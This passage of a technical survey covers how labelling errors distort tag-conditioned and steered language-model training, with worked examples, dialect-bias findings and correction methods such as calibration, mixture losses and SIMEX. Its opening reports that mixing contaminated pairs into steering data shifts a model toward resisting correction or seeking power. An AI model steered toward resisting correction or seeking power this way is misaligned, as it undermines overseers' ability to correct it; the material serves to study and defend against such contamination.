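Anderson and colleagues replaced up to 40% of the pairs for one behaviour with pairs for another. The vector turned towards the second behaviour, whereas random swaps and nonsense sentences had caused little such turning. The effect was clearest when the two behaviours' vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions. For example, the vector for cooperating with other AI systems had a cosine similarity of −0.67 to the vector for resisting correction. Mixing pairs about resisting correction into the cooperation pairs weakened steering towards cooperation and pushed the model towards resisting correction.

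When the two behaviours were similar, such as cooperating with other AI systems and seeking power (similarity 0.80), the changes were smaller and steering towards the intended behaviour sometimes improved, but the model still shifted towards the unwanted behaviour. In the two larger models, however, the unwanted behaviour sometimes did not increase, even when the vectors were opposed.

A developer could easily miss this kind of contamination. Wrong pairs had little effect on the intended behaviour when they made up no more than about 20% of the data, and the contaminated vectors barely changed scores on a short test of general knowledge. When Anderson and colleagues mixed power-seeking pairs into wealth-seeking data, the averaging method that repaired most other damage gave less weight to some of the correct pairs and moved the vector further towards power-seeking.

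### When a more accurate labeller does more harm

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patients to show how much the pattern of errors can matter. Half received a new drug, which raised the log odds of a side effect by 1.0. Three imaginary annotators then read the medical notes and recorded who had suffered the side effect.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
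|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of cases among treated patients, 1% among others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of cases among treated patients, 30% among others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two accurate annotators were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous. The one that made it look safer missed cases mainly among treated patients, and its labels gave a worse estimate of the drug's safety than those of the least accurate annotator.

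In this simulation the label is the outcome, and random flips shrink the effect because a yes-or-no label, unlike a continuous measurement, can only err in one direction. For a conditioned model the tag is the predictor, but the result still applies because an odds ratio is the same whichever variable is the predictor. If "treated" is replaced with "in the dialect", the simulation describes how strongly a tag becomes associated with a side feature. In the dialect example, the true log odds ratio between toxicity and dialect is 0, and the labeller raises it to 1.8.

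None of the three annotators reversed the sign of the effect, but a slightly worse one would have. In this simulation, about 50% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients have the side effect. An annotator that missed just over 40% of the cases among treated patients and 1% among untreated patients would make the drug look protective, even though about 90% of its labels would be correct.

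Yang and Wang found similar problems in real studies. In a trial of a reading programme in 30 American schools, human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44 on pupils' writing. When eight language models graded the same essays, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human graders gave a fairly small effect, and one that agreed less well gave the largest. A study of Russian state television had found that broadcasts tended to credit officials for good economic news, but some models' labels reversed the finding, suggesting that broadcasts tended to blame officials for bad news.

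In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when language models stand in for survey participants, their answers can match human answers well and still be systematically biased.

### Exaggerated and reversed effects

Across the whole collection, label errors cannot exaggerate control over the behaviour itself, because perfect labels already give the maximum control range of 1. They can reverse that control only if the labeller flags harmless passages more often than toxic ones, which is unlikely overall but much more likely within a particular kind of text.

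Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five moderation systems on hateful statements that contain no slurs or swearing, and on harmless statements that look hateful, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. In English, a keyword list flagged 39% of the hateful statements and 53% of the harmless ones. If a developer used that list to tag an even mixture of these statements as good or bad, 43% of the text tagged bad would be hateful, compared with 56% of the text tagged good. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the list would presumably do better on ordinary text.

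A more capable system can work well in one language and hardly at all in another. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a language model built for moderation, flagged 91% of the hateful statements in English and 26% of the harmless ones. In Hindi written in Latin letters, it flagged 23% of the hateful statements and 20% of the harmless ones. The part of the control formula that depends on the labeller, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 0.65 for English and 0.03 for Hindi, so the tag would give almost no control in Hindi.

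Bias can act in either direction for side features. If a group of texts really is more toxic than the rest and the labeller also raises more false alarms there, the tag exaggerates the difference. If the labeller misses most of the toxicity in that group, the tag can reverse the difference.

Suppose that one language makes up 10% of a collection, and that 4% of its passages are toxic, compared with 2% elsewhere. With perfect labels, this language would make up 18% of the text tagged bad. But suppose the labeller reads the language poorly, and flags only 20% of its toxic passages and 1% of its other passages, compared with 90% and 5% elsewhere. The language then makes up only 2.8% of the text tagged bad and 10.5% of the text tagged good. The conditioned model learns to associate the more toxic language with good behaviour, and under the good tag 3.3% of its output in that language is toxic,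 compared with 0.2% of its other output.

### Finding the pattern

Developers who measure error rates separately for each group of texts need to measure both false alarms and misses. Among the eleven languages that Sabadin and colleagues tested, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B raised the fewest false alarms in Hindi, but Hindi was also the language it served worst. An audit that counted only false alarms would therefore rank Hindi as the best served.

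Some differences between groups arise by chance. With ten groups of 100 passages and a true error rate of 10% in every group, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the groups many times to see how large a gap chance produces. They calculate that when the other groups have an error rate of 10%, about 200 passages per group are enough to detect one group with a rate of 20%, and about 800 are enough to detect one with a rate of 15%.

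Those numbers apply to each kind of error. To compare miss rates, a developer needs 200 toxic passages in each group, and only 200 of the dialect's 10,000 passages in the worked example are toxic. For rare behaviours, people who know the dialect may have to write the test cases. Deas and colleagues found that the method used to sort passages into groups also makes mistakes. These mistakes usually make the difference between groups look smaller. If half of the "dialect" passages are really ordinary text, the measured false-alarm rate for the dialect in the worked example falls from 30% to 17.5%.

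A more direct test gives the labeller two versions of a passage that differ in only one feature. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 image requests in five English dialects. One open filter flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English. Labellers can also be too lenient with harmful requests in a dialect. OpenAI's moderation service caught fewer of them in some dialects than in standard English, with the rate falling from 30.0% to 25.4% for Jamaican English.

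Kim and colleagues tested whether filters react to any unusual spelling. They added random typing errors to the standard requests until the altered requests differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a separate model. The typing errors did not reproduce the effect of dialect. The team traced the bias to a lack of dialect in the filter's training data, and largely removed it by retraining the filter with equal amounts of each dialect.

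Matched pairs can mislead if the two versions differ in more than the intended feature. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. When a program used fixed rules to rewrite responses into African American English, all 17 models gave the rewritten versions lower scores on average. But on pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 slightly or clearly preferred the dialect. One possible reason is that the program's versions sounded unnatural. In an earlier test of some of its rules, speakers of the dialect rated the output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human pairs were also mostly tweets, which the models scored on their own rather than as answers to a question, so neither comparison is conclusive. A developer should have speakers of the dialect write the pairs, or at least check them.

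A second labeller can help find errors that nobody thought to test for. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, but Gemma-2-9B did not. When two labellers disagree about a passage, at least one of them is wrong, so people can check those passages first. If the disagreements cluster in a topic or dialect, a content-dependent error is likely.

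When both labellers are language models, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the labels are right, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. The second labeller should therefore be a different type of system, such as a keyword list or a classifier trained on another kind of data. It doesn't need to be very accurate, as long as its mistakes have different causes.

The easiest check is to compare side features, such as dialect, topic, length, source and format, under the two tags. It covers the whole collection and needs no human labels. In the worked example, it would show that the dialect makes up 34% of the text under one tag and 7.6% under the other. However, a difference may be real rather than a labelling error. Crime fiction contains more threats of violence than recipes do, so even a perfect labeller would put more crime fiction under the bad tag.

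To separate the two explanations, a developer can compare only passages with the same true behaviour in the validation subsample. If errors are random, harmless passages under the bad tag should resemble harmless passages under the good tag. In the example, 40% of the harmless passages under the bad tag are in the dialect, compared with 7.6% under the good tag. Checking 400 passages under each tag would yield about 320 harmless ones under the bad tag and about 400 under the good tag, easily enough to reveal the difference.

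The same comparison can find features that the developer did not think to list. The developer trains a simple classifier to predict, from the text alone, which tag a harmless passage carries, and tests it on harmless passages it has not seen. If the classifier does better than chance, the errors depend on content, and the words it relies on suggest what caused them. With only a few hundred checked passages, the classifier will find strong and common patterns, such as a dialect or a file format, but will probably miss a topic that appears in one passage in a thousand.

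## Correcting labels or training with the checked sample

A developer who has checked some of the labeller's work can use the results to change the tags or how the model trains on them. The options range from moving a threshold, which takes almost no effort, to rewriting the training loss, which requires many checks and more computation. Most of these methods come from statistics or image generation, so there is little evidence that they work for behaviour tags.

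### Moving the threshold

If people will only use the good tag, the developer can lower the labeller's threshold until very little toxic text gets that tag, and accept that much of the text with the bad tag will be harmless. In the 1% collection, the lower threshold described earlier cut toxic output under the good tag from 0.11% to 0.014%. The lower threshold also helps with hostile prompts by reducing the good tag's factor from 0.105 to 0.014. A prompt that makes toxic text 90% likely then produces it 11% of the time with the tag instead of 49%.

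Korbak and colleagues tuned the threshold by training a model at each candidate setting. They compared how toxic the models' samples were and how far their predictions strayed from GPT-3's, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. They chose a very strict toxicity threshold of 0.00056. (The appendix prints this as a positive number, but the paper's score is a negative probability, so a minus sign is presumably missing.) For personal information and code style they chose zero, so one detected email address or one style error was enough to give a sentence or line the bad token.

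When they discarded documents instead of tagging sentences, they set looser limits, such as an average toxicity of 0.00078. That makes sense, because the model learns nothing from a discarded document but still learns grammar and facts from a harmless sentence tagged with the bad token.

A lower threshold helps only if the labeller scores missed passages somewhat higher than harmless ones. If it scores veiled insults as low as recipes, no threshold will separate them. Korbak and colleagues could not have noticed such misses while tuning, because Detoxify scored both the training text and the samples.

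### Graded tags

One threshold forces a choice between a pure good tag and a useful bad one. Several thresholds avoid it. Suppose the developer divides the same 100,000 passages into four bands by the labeller's score, using the original threshold, the lower one and a much stricter one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Score band | Toxic passages | Harmless passages | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
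| Lowest | 10 | 69,300 | 0.014% |
| Low | 90 | 24,750 | 0.36% |
| High | 400 | 4,851 | 7.6% |
| Highest | 500 | 99 | 83% |

When each band has its own tag, the lowest tag produces text as clean as the good tag does under the lenient threshold, and the highest tag produces toxic text 83% of the time. The control range between the lowest and highest tags is 0.83, compared with 0.15 for the original pair of tags.

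The statistical counterpart is *regression calibration*, which replaces each measurement with the average true value among cases that have that measurement. In the clinic's survey, 66% of people who said yes really exercise, as do 5% of those who said no, so regression calibration records the two groups as 0.66 and 0.05. Their average pulses differ by 7.3 beats. Dividing that by the 0.61 gap between the recorded values gives 12 beats, the true difference between people who exercise and people who don't.

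A developer can do the same by using the checked sample to find the toxic share in each band and making that share the tag. A tag of 0.08 then means that about 8% of such passages are toxic, and a model that has learned its data perfectly will write toxic text about 8% of the time when given that tag. This makes the tags more accurate but doesn't make the model more controllable. The clinic can extend a straight line from 0.66 to 1, but a language model trained only on tags up to 0.83 has no equivalent rule for higher values, so nobody can be sure what it will write if a user asks for 1.

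LiFi, a 2024 method for controlling generated text, conditions its model on a classifier's continuous scores instead of hard categories. SteerLM's scores from 0 to 9 are also graded in this way, but they are not calibrated. If human raters would give an average of 7.4 to the responses that SteerLM's labeller scores 9 for quality, then the calibrated tag for those responses is 7.4, and a user who requests a 9 is asking for something the training data did not contain.

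Calibrating the lowest band takes many more checks than calibrating the upper ones. By the rule of three, confirming that the lowest band is less than 0.014% toxic would take about 21,000 checks with no errors. In practice, it may be enough to know that this band is the cleanest.

### Repeating a small clean subset

The next option is to find a small set of examples that are almost certainly clean and give them more weight. *Don't Inoculate Everything* does this with a method called stratified inoculation prompting. It repeats the 250 clean answers, which are 5% of the data, under ordinary prompts until they fill 25% of the training positions, and uses the inoculation prompt for everything else.

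The paper's leakage scores, which measure the unwanted trait under prompts that don't ask for it, make it possible to separate the steps.

| Treatment of the clean 5% | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same inoculation prompt as the rest | 53 |
| One neutral prompt | 43 |
| Varied ordinary prompts | 35 |
| Varied ordinary prompts, repeated to fill 25% of training | 22 |

Changing the prompts reduced leakage more than repetition did, and neither required new data. Repeating the 5% subset gave about the same leakage as using five or ten times as many different clean answers once each. Repeating even a 1% subset, roughly 50 answers, greatly reduced leakage. But leakage was slightly higher when the repeated 5% subset filled half of training than when it filled a quarter, mostly because of one setup, financial advice.

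The rest of the data still matters. Training on the 250 clean answers alone, about 20 times each, reduced leakage further, but in the financial setup nearly half of the model's responses failed a basic validity check.

Repetition also makes each mixed answer wrongly included in the clean subset appear five times, which partly explains why so few wrong answers raised leakage so much in the team's error tests.

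A developer could apply this method to good and bad tags by reserving the good tag for passages they are sure of and putting everything else under another tag. The method works because no doubtful text gets an ordinary prompt. Simply repeating checked passages under the good tag would achieve little. If unchecked text with 1% contamination still fills three quarters of that tag's positions, contamination only falls to 0.75%.

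People can't read enough text for that in pretraining. Korbak and colleagues' training set was small by current standards, but it had 1.95 million documents averaging 1,700 tokens. At five minutes each, reading 5% of them would take about 8,000 hours. The developer would have to use the passages that the labeller scores as safest instead, which amounts to setting a very strict threshold and repeating the passages that pass it.

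The choice of clean passages also affects traits other than the unwanted one. In one test, 90% of the training answers appeared under the inoculation prompt and were in French and in capitals. The other 10% were clean. When the clean answers were in French, the model's score for French under an ordinary prompt was 0.69. When they showed neither trait, the score was 0.02, the same as before training. Similarly, if the passages under a good tag contain little of some dialect, a model might stop using that dialect when given the tag, even if the dialect is common under the other tag.

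### Training on the mixture

A developer who knows the contamination of each tag can also leave the tags as they are and build the errors into the loss. Let *T*(*x*) be the probability that a toxic passage reads *x*, and *H*(*x*) the same for a harmless passage. With contamination *b* under the bad tag and *g* under the good tag, and random errors, the text under the two tags follows

*B*(*x*) = (1 − *b*) × *T*(*x*) + *b* × *H*(*x*)

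*G*(*x*) = *g* × *T*(*x*) + (1 − *g*) × *H*(*x*)

These are two equations in two unknowns, so the clean distributions can be recovered:

*T*(*x*) = [(1 − *g*) × *B*(*x*) − *b* × *G*(*x*)] ÷ (1 − *b* − *g*)

*H*(*x*) = [(1 − *b*) × *G*(*x*) − *g* × *B*(*x*)] ÷ (1 − *b* − *g*)

The correction divides by the control range, so a small range magnifies any inaccuracy in *B* and *G*. In the 1% collection, *T* is about 6.5 × *B* − 5.5 × *G*, so small errors in *B* or *G* become large errors in *T*. But *H* is 1.007 × *G* − 0.007 × *B*, which is almost the same as *G*.

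Subtracting distributions is awkward in training, so the usual method works forwards. The model gets two new tokens, one for truly toxic and one for truly harmless text, and learns a distribution for each, *T*′ and *H*′. The loss compares their mixture with the tagged data:

loss for a passage tagged bad = −log[(1 − *b*) × *T*′(*x*) + *b* × *H*′(*x*)]

loss for a passage tagged good = −log[*g* × *T*′(*x*) + (1 − *g*) × *H*′(*x*)]

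With unlimited data and a perfect learner, the loss is lowest when both mixtures match the tagged text. Because the equations have only one solution, *T*′ and *H*′ must then be the true distributions. After training, users supply the harmless token and get text without the contamination. Training takes about twice the computation because the model processes each passage once with each token.

Most developers want cleaner text under the good tag, and that correction depends on *g*, the harder number to measure. If *g* is 0.11%, a check of 1,000 passages with the good tag has about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors. If it found none, the developer would set *g* to zero, and the loss would correct nothing for that tag.

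Contamination varies between prompts because it depends on the base rate, and some prompts lead to toxic text far more often than others. In Chai and colleagues' setup, the classifier reads only the output, so its sensitivity and specificity should vary less between prompts. A developer could combine those two rates with an estimate of how likely each prompt is to lead to toxic text.

### Why the weights have to change as the text grows

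The formulas above apply to whole passages, but a language model learns one token at a time. For a passage with the good tag, the corrected prediction of each token is

*w* × (prediction with the toxic token) + (1 − *w*) × (prediction with the harmless token)

where *w* is the probability that this passage is toxic, given its tag and the text so far. At the first token *w* equals *g*. It would be simpler to keep it there, but that is wrong. In the earlier example, an aggressive opening phrase raised the probability from 0.11% to about 52%. If *w* stayed at 0.11%, the loss would attribute almost all of the abuse that follows to the harmless token, and train that token to continue abusive openings with more abuse. The correction would fail on exactly the passages that need it.

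Na and colleagues proved the corresponding result for diffusion models. A model trained with fixed weights cannot converge to the clean distributions. The weights need to depend on the partly finished picture, and this works if the errors are random and the mixture is invertible. Generators that produce a picture in one step don't need weights that change in this way. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses fixed error rates to turn each requested class into a noisy label, so that training compares generated and real pictures whose labels contain the same kinds of mistakes.

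Na and colleagues get the changing weights by training a separate classifier to predict the noisy label from a picture at every stage of completion, then combining its output with the error rates. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels changed at random. In the table, FID measures how far the overall statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. Class-wise FID does this separately for each class, so pictures of the wrong class make it worse. The last column shows how accurately a classifier trained only on generated pictures labels real ones.

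| Training | FID (lower is better) | Class-wise FID (lower is better) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1.9 | 10.2 | 77.7% |
| Wrong labels, no correction | 2.1 | 30.5 | 47.2% |
| Wrong labels, fixed weights | 3.2 | 16.3 | 63.5% |
| Wrong labels, changing weights | 2.4 | 15.9 | 62.3% |

The correction recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Fixed weights did nearly as well as changing weights on class-wise FID and slightly better on accuracy, even though they provably train the model toward the wrong target. Their main disadvantage was worse overall picture quality. Na and colleagues suspect that the fixed-weight model never generates some kinds of picture. On CIFAR-100, the changing weights raised accuracy only from 15% to 21%, compared with 40% for correct labels.

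Repairing the labels first worked much better there. An ordinary diffusion model reached 42% accuracy when the team trained it on CIFAR-100 pictures relabelled by a classifier designed for noisy data. Adding the corrected loss made almost no difference. Relabelling would probably help less if the errors depended on the content, which these did not.

The test closest to what a developer would face used a million clothing photographs. Their labels came from websites, and only about 62% were right. The team estimated the error rates from 25,000 pictures that also had clean labels, in effect a large validation subsample. The corrected loss improved FID from 6.7 to 4.9 but raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, to 47.8%. One plausible reason for the small gain in accuracy is that the method assumes labelling errors don't depend on the picture, when real ones do.

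The model in *DELTA* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates the true class of each picture from the picture and its label, without using measured error rates. It trains on those estimates and keeps revising them as it improves. With 40% random label errors on CIFAR-10, the model reached a class-wise FID of 13.9, compared with 16.4 for Na and colleagues' method in the same test.

This would be riskier for rare behaviours. In Wu and colleagues' test, 60% of the labels were right, so each label was right more often than not. In the 1% collection, 85% of the passages tagged bad are harmless. A model that has to infer the tag's meaning might settle on another distinction that fits the data better, such as dialect. Wu and colleagues also assume that errors don't depend on the content, which they name as a limitation.

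Tests of these losses on behaviour tags are hard to find and may not exist. The closest work on language models seems to be *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025). It treats each next token in a closed model's training data as a possibly corrupted version of the right one, and corrects the loss with a matrix of token-to-token error rates. The errors are therefore in the text the model predicts, not in the preceding text, where a tag would go.

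### Subtracting the error that the checks reveal

All the methods so far rely on assumptions about the labeller's errors. Another group of methods assumes only that the developer chose the checked passages at random and that the checkers were right.

The obvious way to use the checks is to correct the tags of the checked passages and train on everything. If 1% of passages are checked, this removes about 1% of the errors. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, give the checks more weight. For tags, their loss becomes

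corrected loss = average over all passages of ℓ(machine tag)
\+ average over checked passages of [ℓ(true tag) − ℓ(machine tag)]

where ℓ is the model's loss on a passage with the tag in brackets. The second line estimates how much the labeller's errors change the average loss, and adding it cancels that change. Over many random samples, the result averages out to the loss the model would have had with perfect tags. This is true whatever the pattern of errors, including errors that depend on the content. The loss is called *doubly robust* because it draws on all the data when the labeller is accurate and falls back on the checked sample when it isn't.

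In statistics, *prediction-powered inference* uses the same idea to put confidence intervals around averages, and *design-based supervised learning* uses it in regressions. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning and tested it on 18 text-labelling tasks, finding little bias and confidence intervals of about the right width.

The difficulty with this correction is its high variance. When a developer checks 1% of passages, each checked passage stands for 100. If the machine tag was right, the bracket is zero and the passage counts once. If it was wrong, the passage counts 100 times under the true tag and minus 99 times under the machine tag.

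In the 1% collection, 100 toxic passages carry the good tag, and a random check of 1% of the collection finds one of them on average. The check has a 37% chance of finding none, in which case the loss corrects nothing. It has another 37% chance of finding exactly one, in which case the total is correct, but one passage has to represent all the others. In the remaining 26% of cases, it finds two or more, and the loss behaves as if the good tag covered a negative number of toxic passages.

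Negative weights are also dangerous for a language model. The model can lower the corrected loss without limit by making one checked passage less and less probable under its wrong tag, which teaches it nothing about toxicity in general. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the corrected loss is nearly flat at the ideal model, not that training will end there. The guarantee also weakens as the number of parameters grows relative to the number of checks. With Korbak and colleagues' 124 million parameters and 1,000 checks, it provides almost no assurance. Capping the negative terms would prevent the worst of this but bring back some of the bias.

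Adding the machine labels can make even the estimate of a simple average less precise. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the base rate in the 1% collection from 1,000 random checks. The checks alone give a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. The corrected estimate, which also uses all 100,000 machine labels, has a standard error of 0.69 points, because the labeller's false alarms are five times as common as the behaviour. Replacing each label with its calibrated probability before making the correction reduces the standard error to 0.29 points, slightly better than the checks alone.

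### What happened in 2,361 tests

The largest test of these corrections is a social science study, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published studies. It used the labels in regressions for 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Labels from the more capable models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and those from small models about half the time. The wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, and the model's labelling performance explained only 8%.

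The team tried 21 ways of adding human labels. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, about 10% of tests showed an effect that did not appear with the full set of human labels. Mixing human and machine labels without a correction raised this to 30–40%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false findings to the intended rate, but increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

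The corrections removed bias, as intended, but made the results less precise. A researcher can see the lost precision in a wide confidence interval. A developer who trains on a corrected loss gets no such warning that the model may be wrong in a different direction with each new sample. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* notes that ordinary supervised learning may be better for people who care more about total error than about bias, and most developers probably do. With about 1,000 checks, choosing a threshold or calibrating a score is likely to be more useful than correcting the whole loss, because it requires estimating only a few numbers.

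Baumann and colleagues also removed texts that the human annotators disagreed on, so their checks contained fewer errors than most developers' would. In the corrected loss, a checker's mistake counts as the truth and is multiplied by 100. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem.

### Corrections when the errors follow a dialect

In the earlier dialect example, the labeller raised far more false alarms on one dialect than on other text. With perfect labels, the dialect would make up 10% of the text under each tag. The corrections give very different results, assuming again that the model learns perfectly:

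| Correction | Dialect under the good tag | Dialect under the bad tag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 34% |
| Mixture loss, one set of error rates | 7.3% | 144% |
| Mixture loss, separate rates for the dialect | 10% | 10% |
| Doubly robust loss, 1% checked | 10%, give or take 0.5 points | too erratic to use |

The impossible 144% arises because the mixture loss assumes that false alarms resemble other harmless text. Under that assumption, false alarms can't account for the extra dialect under the bad tag, so the loss attributes the excess to toxic text. A real model can't exceed 100%, but training would push it towards writing nearly all of its toxic text in the dialect. Using the wrong error model is much worse here than making no correction.

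The doubly robust loss makes no such assumption, and it works well for the good tag, where there is plenty of text. For the bad tag, it has to estimate the number of toxic passages in the dialect, which is 200, with a standard error of about 540, so the estimate would be negative in more than a third of samples.

A lower threshold usually makes the bias worse. If the labeller then flags 30% of harmless passages overall but 70% of those in the dialect, the dialect's share under the good tag falls to 4.3%. The developer can restore that share by setting a separate threshold for the dialect, but the labeller will then miss more of the toxic text written in the dialect.

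Calibration can also turn a tag into a marker of dialect. Among flagged passages, 6% of those in the dialect are toxic, compared with 27% of the others. A single calibrated tag of 20% is too high for the dialect and too low for the rest. Separate tags of 6% and 27% are accurate, but if no other kind of text scores about 6%, the 6% tag will appear only on the dialect and the model will learn to associate the two. Wider bands, in which each tag covers several kinds of text, reduce this risk.

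Separate thresholds and error rates only help with features that the developer thought to measure. The doubly robust loss can also correct patterns that nobody has noticed. Reserving the good tag for a random sample of passages that people have checked can do the same, because every dialect and topic then appears among the harmless passages in about its true proportion. Both methods depend on checkers who don't share the labeller's mistakes.

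## Adding known noise and extrapolating back: SIMEX

Unlike the corrections in the previous section, simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) needs neither a formula for the effect of label errors nor a new training loss. A statistician adds more error of the same kind to the data, repeats the analysis to see how the result changes, then extrapolates the trend back to estimate the result with no error. This works with almost any analysis, so a developer could in principle use SIMEX on a language model without knowing how the model responds to wrong tags.

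### From extra error back to none

*Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models* (Cook and Stefanski, 1994) presented the method for numerical measurements. Suppose the random noise in a measurement has a known variance σ². The statistician adds artificial noise with variance λσ², which brings the total variance to (1 + λ)σ², and recalculates the estimate. They repeat this many times at each of several values of λ and average the results for each value to reduce the effect of chance. Then they fit a curve to the averages and extend it to λ = −1, where the total noise variance would be zero.

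Because a yes-or-no label has no variance to increase, *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression* (Küchenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre, 2006) uses the misclassification matrix Π, which lists the probability that each true class receives each label. Randomly relabelling the existing labels with the probabilities in Π produces labels with error Π², doing it again produces Π³, and correct labels correspond to Π⁰. Fractional powers also work for two classes if the labels are better than chance. The added errors must be independent of the original ones.

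In the clinic's exercise survey, the form had 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and its errors had shrunk the difference in pulse from 12 beats to 7.3. To add a round of error, the statistician changes a random 10% of the yes answers to no and 20% of the no answers to yes, without knowing which were right. The difference falls to 4.9 beats on average, and to 3.5 after another round. Counting the form's own errors as the first round, a quadratic curve through the three values gives 10.5 beats at zero rounds, recovering about two thirds of the loss.

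That shortfall is typical. Stefanski and Cook explain in *Simulation-Extrapolation* (1993) that the true curve often bends more sharply near zero error, while a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. They accept some undercorrection because a fuller correction makes the estimate more variable. They also suggest adding noise with up to twice the variance of the original error, although their simulations did not identify a best range.

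Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre compared quadratic and exponential extrapolation curves on simulated data in *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX* (2006). Each dataset had 1,000 cases, a true coefficient of 1 and 20% random errors in each affected variable. They estimated the error rates from 50 checked cases of each class.

| What contains errors | No correction | Quadratic | Exponential |
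|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Predictor, with a second, related predictor in the analysis | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Predictor and outcome | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Predictor and outcome, with the second predictor | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The last row is probably the most relevant to conditioned models. The tag is a predictor, the prompt is a second predictor related to it, and the judge that scores the outputs may make mistakes too.

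The correction also makes the estimate less certain. In the first row, the standard error rose from 0.13 without correction to 0.23 with the quadratic and 0.27 with the exponential. Part of the increase comes from estimating the error rates from the checked sample, since the exponential's standard error was 0.22 when the rates were known. A jackknife method that ignores the sample's uncertainty put the exponential's standard error at 0.19. The team's formula gave the right standard error, but it requires derivatives of the equations that define the estimate, which would be impractical for a language model. The alternative is a bootstrap, which redraws the checked sample and the data many times and repeats the procedure each time.

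### The same steps for a conditioned model

A developer would take the labeller's sensitivity and specificity from the checked sample and randomly flip the stored tags at the error rates these imply. They would train a new model on the data with the flipped tags and measure how often it shows the behaviour under each tag. They would then flip the tags again, train and measure another model, and extrapolate the measurements back to tags with no errors.

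The extrapolated value estimates the control range that the same training would achieve with correct labels. A perfect learner would always reach 1, but real models also fall short for reasons other than label errors, such as prompts that outweigh the tag. If the control range is 0.60 now and the extrapolated value is 0.63, better labels are probably not worth buying.

The perfect learner is still useful for testing the method because the right answer is known. Suppose half of the passages are toxic and the labeller mislabels a random 10% of each class. With zero, one and two extra rounds of noise, the total share of wrong labels is 10%, 18% and 24.4%, and the control range is 0.80, 0.64 and 0.512. The standard errors in the table are calculated for a developer who reads 1,000 outputs per tag from each model, and they leave out differences between training runs.

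| Curve | Estimated control range with no errors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Quadratic | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The exponential curve is exact here because each round multiplies the control range by 0.8. The quadratic is nearly right on average, but it magnifies chance differences so much that a straight line would often be closer in a single attempt.

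### A rare behaviour defeats the curve

In the 1% collection, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the same procedure fails for the control range and works for the good tag:

| Rounds of error | Control range | Toxic share under the good tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original labels) | 0.153 | 0.106% |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.205% |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.297% |
| 0, by quadratic | 0.27 | about 0% |
| 0, true value | 1 | 0% |

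An exponential curve does no better than the quadratic on the control range. Even a labeller with about half as much error (the matrix Π^½) would have a control range of only 0.27, and one with a tenth as much would have 0.65. Most of the rise happens just before the errors disappear, because even a few false alarms outnumber the real cases. Adding noise only produces points at the other end of the curve, which is so smooth and flat that the rise can't be predicted from it.

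The toxic share under the good tag grows by almost the same amount each round, so nearly any fitted curve extrapolates back to zero. This is the more useful result because most developers care about that tag, but measuring it takes many outputs. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the extrapolated share has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, which is larger than the contamination. Reducing the error to 0.02 points would take about 770,000 outputs from each model, which would require an automatic judge.

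### Testing the extrapolation on published experiments

Published uses of SIMEX on language-model training are hard to find and may not exist. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) considers SIMEX for regressions on machine-labelled text, but leaves it out of its tests because likelihood methods are simpler when hand-made labels are available. That reason applies less well to language models, because their training has no comparably simple correction.

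Some experiments added known noise by using deliberately wrong labels, which is the first half of SIMEX, and also measured the result with correct labels. Extrapolating from only the wrong-label results and comparing the estimate with the correct-label result is a fair test of SIMEX. The calculations below do this for Peng and Jin's image generators and for the leakage scores from *Don't Inoculate Everything*, plotting each score against the share of wrong examples.

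| Experiment | Score at the lowest error rate used | Line | Quadratic | Measured with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, requested class produced | 84.2% (9% wrong) | 93.9% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100, requested class produced | 54.3% (9% wrong) | 61.1% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Leakage of an unwanted trait | 29.7 (5% wrong) | 26.9 | 25.9 | 22.4 |

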